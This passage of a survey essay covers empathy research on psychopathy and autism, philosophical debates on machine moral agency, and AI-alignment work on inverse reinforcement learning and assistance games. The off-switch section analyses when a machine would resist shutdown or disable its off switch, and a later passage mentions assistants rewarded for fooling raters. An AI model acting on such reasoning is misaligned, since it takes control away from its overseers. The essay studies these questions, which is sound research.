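In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students read dilemmas about, for example, harming one person to save several, and said whether the harmful act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Those with more psychopathic traits, especially emotional coldness, were more willing to do it but no more likely to call it acceptable. Among criminal offenders, *Rational, emotional, or both?* found no meaningful link between total psychopathy scores and moral decisions, though individual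 components of psychopathy were associated with different decisions.

Harming one person to save several isn't clearly immoral, so these answers are a poor measure of bad character. The gap between judgement and choice is still roughly what we would expect if these students knew the same rules as everyone else but cared less about the people the rules protect. But their knowledge of the rules may not be entirely normal. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an online study that asked some participants for their own opinion of an act and others for society's. It suggests that people high in psychopathy differ both in their personal standards and in what they think society's standards are.

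### Feeling with others on request

Harma Meffert, Valeria Gazzola and colleagues (2013) studied how psychopaths' brains respond to other people's experiences. They scanned 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other participants watching videos of two people's hands interacting, sometimes affectionately and sometimes painfully. The researchers also gave participants similar experiences in the scanner, to see which brain regions each person used for their own sensations and emotions.

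When the offenders simply watched the videos, these regions responded less than they did in the comparison group. The researchers then told both groups to try to feel what the people in the videos were feeling, and the difference between them shrank markedly. Meffert and colleagues concluded that psychopaths can respond vicariously to others but do so less spontaneously.

Brain activity of this kind isn't the same as caring, and it may not even be empathy. An offender who follows the instruction might only be imagining how it would feel to have his own hand hit. Jean Decety and colleagues (2013) found some support for this when they scanned 121 prisoners looking at pictures of injuries. The most psychopathic prisoners showed a typical response to pain when they imagined the injury happening to themselves but an abnormal one when they imagined it happening to someone else, so the wording of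 the instruction seems to matter.

Psychopaths may also be less inclined to notice what other people see. In a 2018 experiment, Lindsay Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers showed prisoners a picture of a figure in a room with dots on the walls and asked how many dots there were. People normally hesitate if the figure can see a different number of dots than they can, even though the figure's view is irrelevant to the question. Psychopathic prisoners were less affected by the figure's view. But when asked to report what the figure saw, they did about as well as the other prisoners.

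"Recognition without care" is therefore a little too simple as a description of psychopathy. A psychopath can pay close attention to a customer's hopes while selling him a worthless car, then give him no thought once he has paid. Unlike Herman's museum helper, who overlooked people who weren't at the back door, a psychopath can overlook even people standing in front of him, unless he wants something from them.

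People who have given a kidney to a stranger are at the other extreme. Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz, Abigail Marsh and colleagues (2018) scanned 25 of these donors and 27 similar people who had not donated. Each participant watched a stranger receive painful pressure on a thumbnail, then received it too. In the anterior insula, a region that responds to pain and other unpleasant events, the reactions to the stranger's pain and to one's own overlapped more in donors than in non-donors. Marsh's group had previously found that donors tended to have a larger right amygdala, which also responded more strongly to frightened faces. Researchers have reported the opposite pattern in psychopaths.

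Meffert's and Brethel-Haurwitz's teams used different tasks, so we can't place the psychopaths and kidney donors they studied on a single scale of neural overlap. The groups were also small, and the donors had already given their kidneys when they were scanned. They might show more overlap because they care about strangers and so watch them more closely. People can probably also become very generous in more than one way, as the effective altruists suggest. Some AI researchers have tried to train a similar overlap into artificial networks.

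Psychopathy is good evidence that recognition isn't enough for moral competence, but weaker evidence that a lack of care explains why psychopaths behave badly. The checklist gives points for impulsiveness, irresponsibility and a varied criminal record, so a high score partly reflects bad behaviour itself. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, notes that psychopaths also have many problems governing themselves, which might impair their ability to respond to reasons of any kind. To isolate the effect of missing care, we would need to study people who are callous but also calm and prudent, some of whom may behave quite well as long as they expect bad behaviour to be caught.

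### Autism and the assumption of missing empathy

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett used autism to argue against Hume. She took autistic people to lack empathy. If moral agency required empathy, they would not be moral agents. Yet many are conscientious and try hard to work out what they ought to do. Kennett concluded that moral agency depends on a concern to act for good reasons, which she compared with Kant's idea of duty. On her account, psychopaths fail as moral agents because they don't take reasons seriously, including reasons that concern their own future.

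Scholten van Aschat (2025), in *Modern sentimentalism is generally ‘Kantian rationalism in sentimentalist clothes’*, describes the replies, including the objection that autistic people may follow moral rules only because they like rules. Someone who returns a lost wallet for the same reason he alphabetises his books doesn't seem to be acting morally.

Victoria McGeer thought that moral motivation still came from feeling, though not from empathy. She argued that people can have a strong concern for order and structure, which can lead them to value larger ends and put their own desires second. An autistic person might therefore be morally motivated by emotion without being moved by anyone's distress. Heidi Maibom objected that McGeer had conceded Kennett's position, because if a person uses reason to decide which ends are worth pursuing, then reason makes the action moral. Scholten van Aschat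 thinks the objection also applies to several other sentimentalists, including Maibom herself.

If either Kennett or McGeer is right, people can behave well without adopting what others want, and the two-part view is false as an account of competence. But both assumed that autistic people typically lack the empathy that motivates other people, and more recent research doesn't support that.

Part of the confusion comes from using "empathy" for both perspective-taking and concern. In 2010 Alice Jones and colleagues tested both in 96 boys aged 9 to 16: some were autistic, some had psychopathic tendencies, some had other conduct problems, and a comparison group had none of these. The boys with psychopathic tendencies were about as good as the comparison group at taking another person's perspective, but reported less empathy for victims of aggression. The autistic boys had difficulty with perspective-taking,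 but their empathy for victims was similar to the comparison group's.

Geoffrey Bird and colleagues (2010) found something similar with brain imaging. They measured how autistic and non-autistic adults responded to another person's pain, and tested them for *alexithymia*, difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions. People with more alexithymia had weaker responses in the anterior insula whether or not they were autistic. Once the researchers took this into account, they found no difference between the groups. About half of autistic people have alexithymia, compared with about one in twenty non-autistic people, so a study that ignores it can easily make autism look like a lack of empathy.

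Even the difficulty with recognition is less severe than philosophers have often assumed. Scholten van Aschat repeats the older claim that autistic people have trouble understanding that others have minds. Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau (2019) reviewed the research behind this claim and found that many of the original results failed to replicate and that the standard tests depend heavily on language skills.

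Some of the misunderstanding may also be mutual. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, proposed that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble reading each other, which he called the *double empathy problem*. In a 2020 experiment by Catherine Crompton and colleagues, chains of autistic people passed a story along as accurately as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains did worse. A larger study by Crompton's group in 2025 found no disadvantage for mixed chains, so the evidence for Milton's idea is conflicting. Both studies suggest that autistic people can communicate well with one another.

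Autistic people differ a lot, and boys' reports of their own feelings are imperfect evidence. But many autistic people seem to care about others in the ordinary way, and some have to work harder to find out what others want. This fits the two-part view fairly well. Recognition doesn't have to be quick or intuitive for someone to treat others well. A man who can't tell from his colleague's face that she is upset can ask her, and then bring her tea or leave her alone, whichever she prefers.

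Kennett's argument needs only one person who reliably does the right thing without feeling for others, and such people may exist. But we can't identify them from a diagnosis of autism. We would have to measure someone's concern for others, find it missing, and show that they still behave well. The philosopher Elisa Aaltola has used autism to argue for the opposite conclusion. As Semler recounts, Aaltola held that autistic people share others' feelings but are bad at identifying them, while psychopaths identify them well but don't share them, and she inferred that moral agency requires shared feeling. Her account of what autistic people feel fits the evidence better, but her inference has the same weakness as the one from psychopathy, because psychopaths have problems besides a lack of shared feeling.

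### Véliz's zombies and Semler's robot

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and acts like one, but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines such a creature giving to charity, defending the vulnerable and insulting people, without feeling pleasure or guilt. She argues that neither zombies nor algorithms are moral agents, because a being that feels nothing can't value anything and so can't act for moral reasons.

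Véliz describes a robot that sees a person struggling with her groceries and offers to carry them. On the two-part view, the robot has recognised what the woman wants and adopted it as a goal. Véliz denies that it wants to help, because it has no idea how aching arms feel. The woman's difficulty is only an instruction to it, not a reason. She thinks the robot's values could at most be a list of items, each with a number for its importance. Edgeworth's coefficient of sympathy is such a number. If Véliz is right, his formula can describe how a caring person chooses but leaves out what makes the choice a caring one.

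Véliz thinks we need some experience of pleasure and pain to sympathise with others, because we decide how to act partly by imagining what we might make them feel. She doesn't think we must have felt a particular pain to sympathise with it, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

Semler, whose doctoral supervisors included Véliz, disagrees. Semler imagines a robot with every capacity that moral agency requires except consciousness, and asks whether it would lack anything essential. The robot would have to act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand why some acts are wrong. Semler argues that it could do all four without feeling anything.

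Acting intentionally requires beliefs and desires, but neither has to involve feelings. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard needn't either. Many philosophers define a desire by its role in producing action, and a machine's internal state could play the same role. A robot without feelings could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do, even though it couldn't know what pain is like. Semler points out that we understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although we can't imagine what the octopus goes through.

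Véliz could answer that having felt at least some pain helps us see why the octopus's pain matters. Semler replies that a little experience may not help much. Having been sad doesn't make someone understand depression, and a depressed friend might resent the suggestion that it does. This is a good reply about understanding what depression is like, but it is less convincing about motivation, because a person who has had toothache knows why anyone would want it to stop.

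Semler treats motivation separately, and argues that a robot without consciousness could still desire that other people do well. It might even have more desires about others than about itself, because it would get no pleasure from satisfying its own. Such a robot would be the opposite of a psychopath, who feels his own pain and ignores other people's. But a machine that wants nothing for itself doesn't automatically want anything for us, so someone would have to give it those desires. Véliz makes a related point when she cites the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal.

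Nobody can yet test these claims as Blair and Aharoni tested theirs. Semler concedes that the argument is partly speculative, because no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness, but claims to have at least shifted the burden of proof to the other side. Philosophers also disagree about responsibility. Neil Levy has argued that a person can be responsible as long as information is available for reasoning and action, with or without any feeling attached. Madva (2019) argues against him in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*

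### Sparrow on remorse and good advice

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, bases his objection on what it is to face a moral decision. In his main example, Adam must decide whether doctors should go on treating his father, who is in a coma. With treatment, his father would probably live another ten years in poorer health, but without it he would probably die and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise, does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

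Sparrow thinks Adam has behaved foolishly, although we wouldn't say that about someone who used an app to calculate mortgage payments. Anyone could do the mortgage calculation for us. The decision about his father belongs to Adam, and if it turns out badly, any remorse will be for what he himself did. Sparrow argues that nothing is a decision *for* a machine in this way, because we can't make sense of a machine whose life is blighted by guilt or transformed by forgiveness. He concludes that machines can offer only "a shallow simulacrum of ethics".

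Sparrow also argues that moral advice gets its weight from the life of the person who gives it. Machines have had no such lives, and they lack the faces and bodies by which we judge whether remorse is sincere. He concludes that we couldn't tell a wise machine from a foolish one.

The argument about faces is weaker than the one about remorse, because people take moral advice from letters and from authors who died centuries ago, and someone with a paralysed face can be wise and sorry. We could also distinguish a wise machine from a foolish one by following their advice for a few years. Sparrow would say that this measures reliability, which is the wrong standard for ethics, but reliability seems a good standard from the point of view of any of the three patients waiting for an organ.

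Barbosa and Costa (2024), in *The heart of an AI*, argue more directly that AI lacks a moral sense because it lacks sympathy. They begin with the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot can save only one of two people from drowning and chooses a policeman over a twelve-year-old girl because his chance of survival is better. Many viewers think a person with feelings would have chosen the girl. But sympathy for one person can harm others, as it did when the students moved Sheri Summers up the waiting list and left other children worse off. There may be a good reason to save the girl, such as the years of life ahead of her, but a robot could take that into account without feeling sorry for her.

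### Behaving well and being a moral agent

Véliz, Sparrow and Semler mainly ask what it takes to be a moral agent, meaning someone who can act for moral reasons and deserve praise or blame. The competence reading of the two-part view is about good behaviour instead. A toddler, for example, can be gentle without being a moral agent. Semler suggests that psychopaths may be moral agents who exercise that agency badly.

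One of Véliz's arguments is about behaviour. She expects a machine without feelings to pursue substitutes for what matters, and to go wrong when the two diverge. A robot that avoids making people cry would usually act kindly, but it would refuse to vaccinate children. Its programmers could add an exception for vaccines, but it would then fail in the next case they hadn't foreseen.

This is a serious worry about machines that follow crude rules, but it isn't clear that feelings would fix it. A robot with a good model of what the child and her parents want over the next ten years would give the injection, while a nurse who couldn't bear the crying might not. Véliz also wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, and that people can only program it differently. Language models now often change their answers when someone gives them an argument, though this doesn't settle whether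 they respond to it as a reason.

Semler's view of existing AI systems in the doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) is much closer to Véliz's. Semler argues they lack the mental states that intentional action requires and have only minimal moral competence. Semler also thinks it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to them, even if they decide reliably and accurately, because what ought to be a moral action then becomes mere behaviour. That is hard to accept where lives are at stake. If a machine allocated kidneys more fairly than a hospital committee, the patients would have a strong reason to prefer the machine.

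But they would need to know that it would keep doing so. Semler imagines an oracle that usually makes the right decision by no discernible method, and observes that even a strict utilitarian might hesitate to rely on it. The research on psychopathy is another reason for caution. The prisoners Aharoni studied could distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention, and the students with psychopathic traits judged the dilemmas much as their classmates did but were more willing to do the harm. A machine's good answers to moral questions are therefore only weak evidence of what it will do when it has something to gain.

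Véliz and Sparrow both want people to remain responsible for what their machines do. Véliz warns that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and use them will escape blame. That is a good reason to write the law carefully, but it isn't evidence about whether a particular machine is a moral agent. Semler argues that any entity that meets the criteria for moral agency should count as a moral agent, whether or not we want it to.

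Semler nevertheless argues in *Moral Agents Unlike Us* that we could have reason to reserve some decisions for humans even if a machine without consciousness met all the criteria. Such a machine would differ from us in its moral status and what it could feel. A defendant might reasonably want the judge who sends him to prison to know what it is like to lose a year with his children, even if a machine would have given the same sentence.

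## 2000–2022: Machines that infer what people want and act on it

While philosophers argued about whether a machine without feelings could be a moral agent, computer scientists worked on the narrower problem of how a machine could learn what someone wants by watching what they do. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined this problem precisely in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and produces behaviour, whereas in *inverse reinforcement learning* the system observes behaviour and has to find a reward function which that behaviour serves.

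This turns recognition, the first half of the two-part view, into an algorithm, and leaves out adoption.

### Ann's walk to the café

Suppose Ann passes a café two minutes from her door every morning and walks to another one ten minutes away. If she is choosing well, she must prefer the second café enough to justify eight extra minutes of walking.

The general condition compares what a person does in each situation with everything else they could have done. If a* is what they do in situation s, then for every alternative a,

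Σ P(s′ | s, a*)·V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that doing a in situation s leads to situation s′. V(s′) is the total reward the person can expect from s′ onwards if they carry on as usual, and the sums run over all possible next situations. Oh derives the condition from the definition of optimal behaviour in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The condition means that no other action would lead, on average, to a better future.

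Too many reward functions pass this test. The second café's coffee may be worth nine extra minutes to Ann, or it may be worth ninety. A reward of zero for everything also passes, because every choice is then equally good. Ng and Russell therefore described the whole set of reward functions that fit, then gave three algorithms for finding one.

Early methods picked the reward function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later methods assume that people are *noisily rational*, according to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). A noisily rational person usually picks the better option and makes most of their mistakes when little is at stake.

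### A machine with no goal of its own

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out two flaws in having a robot learn a person's reward function and then follow it. First, a robot that watched someone get their morning coffee and adopted their reward function would want coffee for itself, when it ought to want the person to have coffee. Second, people doing a task efficiently are poor teachers. Someone making coffee as fast as possible doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot is left on the hotplate.

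Their alternative is now usually called an *assistance game*. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a set of numbers, θ, describing what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the machine has only a probability for each possible θ, which it updates as it watches the person act.

In this game, the machine fully adopts the person's wants. Edgeworth's formula added a fraction of another person's utility to one's own, but this machine has no utility of its own. It resembles Semler's imaginary robot, which had desires about other people and few about itself, except that the machine starts out not knowing what the person wants.

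Because the person and the machine share a reward, the person has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrated this with office supplies. A person makes two items, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.51, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips. A robot that expects her to ignore it learns only that θ is above 0.5. If it considers all such values equally likely, it guesses 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each slightly misrepresents her preference but gets her more of what she wants, which an observer who took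 her behaviour at face value would not allow for.

The game also assumes that θ stays fixed. At breakfast Ben wants to stay sober, but in the evening he wants a drink. A programmer could write a single θ that covers both times, but would have to decide whether his evening request reflects what he wants or is a lapse. Having the machine fully adopt Ben's wants settles how much weight he gets, but not which of his wants should get it.

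### Ask, act or switch off

A machine with a fixed goal normally has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve much once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that a machine unsure of its goal can have a reason to leave its off switch working.

In their game, the machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait. If it waits, a person who knows what the act is worth either allows it or presses the switch. Suppose the machine thinks the act is worth +1 to her with probability 0.7 and −2 with probability 0.3, and switching off is worth 0. Its options are then worth:

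- Acting at once: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1
- Switching itself off: 0
- Letting her decide: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The person allows the act if it is good and prevents it if it is bad, so asking her saves an expected loss of 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, if the person always decides correctly, asking is never worse than the other options and is strictly better whenever the machine is at all unsure whether the act is good or bad. Even when the machine is 99% sure the act is good, the expected value of asking is 0.99, compared with 0.97 for acting.

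The result weakens if she makes mistakes. Suppose she decides wrongly with probability e, whatever the act is worth. Asking then yields 0.7(1 − e) − 0.6e, or 0.7 − 1.3e. This is above 0.1 as long as e is below about 0.46, so the machine would defer to someone who does only a little better than chance. The machine that is 99% sure would defer only to someone who is wrong less than about 2% of the time.

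Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In one version of the noisily rational model, she would allow the good act 73% of the time and the bad one only 12%. Asking would then yield 0.44 in the original example.

A machine should sometimes ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not show her a big red off switch, because it has reliable information about what it is supposed to do and she doesn't know much about driving.

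But a machine can also be certain and wrong. Suppose it is sure that the act is worth +1 when it is actually worth −2. It expects 1 from acting and 1 − e from asking, so unless it believes that the person never makes mistakes (e = 0), it acts without asking and she loses 2. The machine can't distinguish this case from that of the toddler's car. The argument for deference therefore protects people least when the machine is certain and wrong, which is when they would most want an off switch.

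Designers can't fix this by making the machine as unsure as possible, because it would then be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that usefulness falls more steeply with uncertainty when the machine has more actions to choose from. They also assumed that the machine can learn about the act only from the person. If it had another source, it might disable the off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

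The machine in this game defers because the person knows something it doesn't. It attaches no importance to her having the final say, unless that is part of θ. As the machine learns what she wants, the value of asking her shrinks towards zero, and eventually becomes negative if she is fallible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise assumes that the robot can't always trust the human to be rational. The game therefore doesn't support the view that people are entitled to switch off their own machines even when doing so is a mistake.

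### Ben's wants and Ben's mistakes

To learn what someone wants from what they do, a machine has to know which of their actions are mistakes. If Ben drinks on Tuesday night, he may want to drink, or he may want to stay sober and fail. If he drinks every Tuesday, a program that assumes noisy rationality (that people do what they want, apart from random mistakes) will lean towards the first explanation, because random mistakes don't recur so regularly. But the program could be wrong, because addiction can lead someone to make the same mistake every week.

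Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether a machine could learn a person's wants and failings together. They used *planner* to mean whatever turns a person's reward function into everything that person does. Ben's planner includes his intelligence, biases and lapses. They generously assumed that the machine already knows what Ben would do in every possible situation, so it could learn nothing more by watching him.

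Even then, every reward function fits his behaviour if we combine it with a suitable planner. Three of the extreme combinations are:

- Ben wants nothing, and his planner would make him behave as he does whatever he wanted.
- Ben wants, at each moment, to do exactly what he is doing, and he is perfectly rational.
- Ben wants, at each moment, to do anything except what he is doing, and he always makes the worst possible choice.

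Some ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change what Ben should do. Others go away if the machine watches people in enough different situations, but the one Armstrong and Mindermann identified remains. They also showed that, whatever the machine does, Ben might have a reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

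When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. We can calculate Ben's behaviour from any pair that fits it, so no such pair can be much simpler than a plain description of that behaviour. The three extreme pairs consist of that description and a line or two of extra code, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be.

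Every sensible pair of planner and reward function also has a reversed version. Suppose the true account is that Ben wants to stay sober and mostly plans well. The reversed account puts a minus sign in front of his reward function and another in front of his planner, which describes him as wanting not to stay sober and planning to get the opposite of what he wants. The two signs cancel, so both accounts predict the same behaviour, and the signs add almost nothing to the length of the program. A machine that chose between the accounts by their simplicity would therefore have no good reason to help Ben rather than thwart him.

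These results rest on the mild assumption that steps such as reversing a sign are short in the programming language used. Armstrong and Mindermann didn't prove that the sensible account is longer than the extreme ones, but they gave good reasons to think so. In one well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. A sensible planner must include how large that effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements of what counts as irrational also vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of the questions. A program would have to include one particular set of them.

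A machine needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions* to single out the right pair. These are assumptions about people's wants or reasoning that it can't learn by observing behaviour. For example, we might assume that Ben's regret on Wednesday morning is evidence that Tuesday's drink was a mistake, while someone else might attribute his regret to the hangover.

Observing how a person's brain reaches a decision may help us infer what they want. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob, who is betting as if his were even stronger. Her call fits two explanations: she wants his money and is judging by the cards, or she wants to flatter him by losing and is judging by his confidence. If we could see that her brain was calculating odds from the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have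 to know which part of her brain represents "the chance that I win", and that requires assumptions too.

People constantly infer one another's wants and often agree, so they must share many such assumptions. This is no problem for the motivation reading of the two-part view, which requires only that people can somehow infer wants. It is harder to reconcile with the rightness reading, which was supposed to start from facts about what people want and end with what we should do for them. If we can't find out what Ben wants without deciding which of his choices are mistakes, we have to make some evaluations before we adopt any of his wants. Economists and philosophers had already met this difficulty when they tried to say which preferences should count.

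### Several people, or everyone

In an assistance game with one person, the machine doesn't have to weigh different people's wants against each other. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that serves several people with different wants and tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. This gives everyone equal weight, provided someone has already put their rewards on a common scale.

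When a machine serves several people at once, they have a reason to mislead it. Suppose Ann and Ben share an office. Ann likes it at 19 degrees, Ben likes it at 23, and the thermostat is set to the average of what they ask for. If Ben claims to like 27 degrees, he gets his 23. Fickinger and colleagues explored how far this incentive shrinks in a game where people have to show their preferences by choosing options for themselves before the machine acts. Ben would then have to sit in a 27-degree room for a while to make his claim believable, and he might decide it wasn't worth it.

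The most ambitious proposal, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), concerns what a very powerful AI should aim at and covers all of humanity. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would predict what we would choose if we knew more, thought faster, lived up to our own ideals and had matured further together. It would then act on the wants that converge.

This proposal applies informed preference to a whole species and includes higher-order desires. Ben wishes he were someone who didn't want the drink, so the machine would predict what that person wants. The proposal specifies whose wants count and roughly which ones. It relies on people's wants converging instead of assigning them weights, which helps only if they do converge. The machine would also have to separate people's wants from their mistakes before correcting them, so it would need the same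 assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal, that people's extrapolated wishes may not converge and that nobody knows how to write such a program. Yudkowsky considered his essay on the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it.

### A robot in the cat's place

In assistance games, the machine's only task is to serve someone. Most robots have other tasks, and the people and animals around them mainly need them to be considerate. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built a learner that pursues its own task while giving some weight to others in its environment.

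*Q-learning* is a form of reinforcement learning in which the system estimates how much reward it can expect after taking each action in each situation. In the empathic version, the robot also imagines that it has swapped places with the other agent, and uses its own estimates to value that position. It then chooses actions by a blend of the two:

β × (value of my position) + (1 − β) × (value of the other's position, if I were in it)

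Bussmann and colleagues called the parameter β "selfishness". At β = 1, the robot ignores the other agent. At β = 0.5, it gives itself and the other agent equal weight, which corresponds to a = 1 in Edgeworth's formula. At β = 0.75, it gives the other agent a third of the weight it gives itself.

They tested it in two small grid worlds. In the first, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns a point for every step it keeps running, up to 500 steps. If the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. A harmed robot stops working and a harmed cat leaves the room. The cat is the only danger, so a selfish robot benefits from getting rid of it. The more selfish robots harmed the cat more often, survived longer and learned faster. The less selfish ones took more training but eventually learned to survive without harming it.

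In the second world, a robot and a human, who again moves at random, collect nine batteries. Each agent's first battery is worth 1, its second 0.9, its third 0.8 and so on. One agent with all nine gets 5.4, while two agents who split them five and four get 7.4 in total. Rewards were most equal at β = 0.5. At β = 0.25 the robot took fewer batteries than the human, even though the human moved at random.

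This case is much like Ann and Ben dividing food, and the result again depends heavily on the shape of the utility function. Here, though, the robot has to estimate the other's utility, and it does so as Smith thought we do, by changing places. It also makes the kind of mistake Smith noticed in an onlooker who imagines his own living soul in a dead man's body, because it assumes that a cat has the same rewards as itself. A robot rewarded for plugging itself into the wall would conclude that the cat would like to be plugged in too. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledged this problem and suggested treating physical harm as a concern most agents share, while being more careful about other rewards.

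The experiments also left out most of what makes recognition hard. The researchers hand-coded the swap, and the robot could imagine the cat's position even when the cat was out of sight. There was only one other agent at a time, and it had no plans that the robot could misread. The results show that a weight on others' welfare can change what a learner does in roughly the way Edgeworth's formula predicts.

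Later researchers replaced the swap with a better guess at what the other agent wants. The learner in *EMOTE* (2023) uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the other agent's rewards, then trains on a weighted sum of those and its own. In one task, the learner can press a button to open a door for the other agent, but doing so leaves the learner somewhat worse off.

### Helping without knowing the goal

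Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, tried to train an agent to help another without recognising what the other wants. The helper gets no information about the other agent's goal. It learns to increase the number of situations that agent could reach, because having more options usually makes it easier to get whatever one wants.

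They measured this in three ways. The most direct is to count the states the other agent, called the leader, might be in after a given number of steps. The second, entropy, also takes into account how likely each state is, so ten equally likely states score higher than ten states of which one is almost certain. The third, which takes the least computation, measures how evenly the probability of the leader's next move is spread over the available moves.

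In the simplest task, the leader wanted an apple behind a door, and only the helper could hold the door open by standing on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand there. In another task, the door was always open and the apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor, so the leader only needed a clear path. Far-sighted helpers kept out of the way, but some short-sighted ones blocked the entrance to the corridor because the leader would have few options in a dead end.

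The method did well in two harder tasks. In one, two agents could pick up an apple only by standing on different sides of it at the same time. A leader with a helper trained this way earned about as much as one whose helper shared its reward. In the other, a game of tag, three helpers protected a leader from pursuers, who caught it less often than when the helpers shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggested that this was because their helpers got feedback at every step, while the others got it only when the leader was caught.

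In both harder tasks the researchers calculated the leader's options directly from its internal decision rule, which nobody can do with a person. They also used the one-step measure, which is highest when the leader is equally likely to move in any direction. Someone who knows exactly where she is going, like Ann on her way to the second café, would therefore score low and appear to need help.

The theory behind the method is that most possible goals are easier to reach with more options. This may not hold for a particular goal, and people sometimes want fewer options. Ben might ask Ann to keep his bank card until the morning. A helper that looked one evening ahead would give it back to him. One that looked ten years ahead might keep it, since addiction would reduce his later options, but it might also keep the card of a healthy man who only wanted to buy lunch. The programmer has to choose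 how far ahead the helper looks, and that choice helps determine which of a person's wants count, as informed preference did for the philosophers.

### Assistance games since 2022

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten or fewer possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the building game Minecraft with over 10^400 possible goals. An assistant helps a person build a house in a space 11 blocks by 10 by 10, but can't see the person's plan. They gain a point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point for each mistake.

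A standard learning algorithm did badly because its early guesses were mostly wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates recognition from action. One part of its network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero then uses these predictions to plan.

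With a simulated builder, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house, and the builder needed 179 actions instead of 245. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built only about 3%. Real people rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If someone removed one wrong block, it often removed others that were wrong in the same way.

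This is the best evidence so far that a machine can fully adopt a person's goal while still uncertain what that goal is, in a task of some size. It also shows that the machine needs to know beforehand how people are likely to act. Laidlaw and colleagues found that simulated builders that pursued the plan as well as they could predicted real people's actions poorly and built much too fast. Builders that copied human data predicted people better but worked too slowly. Training with a mixture of the two produced the best assistants.

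The researchers could create that mixture because they had shown each participant the plan as a transparent outline on the screen, so they knew that any block outside it was a mistake. This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by supplying the goal in advance. The assistant still has to work out which house a new person wants, but not how to distinguish what people want from their mistakes. This method isn't available for Ben's evening, because nobody has a similar plan of what he wants from it.

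Researchers are still working on the basic game. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps the usual assumption that the person and the robot both know in advance how likely each goal is. Laidlaw and colleagues' paper only proposes extending the game to language models. One model could play a person with a task, while another, which had read the task description, judged whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear. It would also gain less from merely appearing to succeed than it would in training on people's ratings, which can reward an assistant for fooling the rater.

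## 2022–2025: The dispute over whether kindness comes easily to a capable mind

In an assistance game, the programmer writes the machine's care for a person into its reward. Developers of large neural networks have less control, because a network acquires its dispositions in training. Some researchers hope that training will make such systems kind anyway, particularly if it rewards them for getting on with others. Most children, after all, become reasonably kind after a few years of being praised for sharing and scolded for hurting others.

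Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argued against this hope in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). He accepted that kindness helped our ancestors have more children, presumably by making it easier to form alliances. But they could have got the same benefits in other ways, such as building a record of honesty or having intentions that others could easily read.

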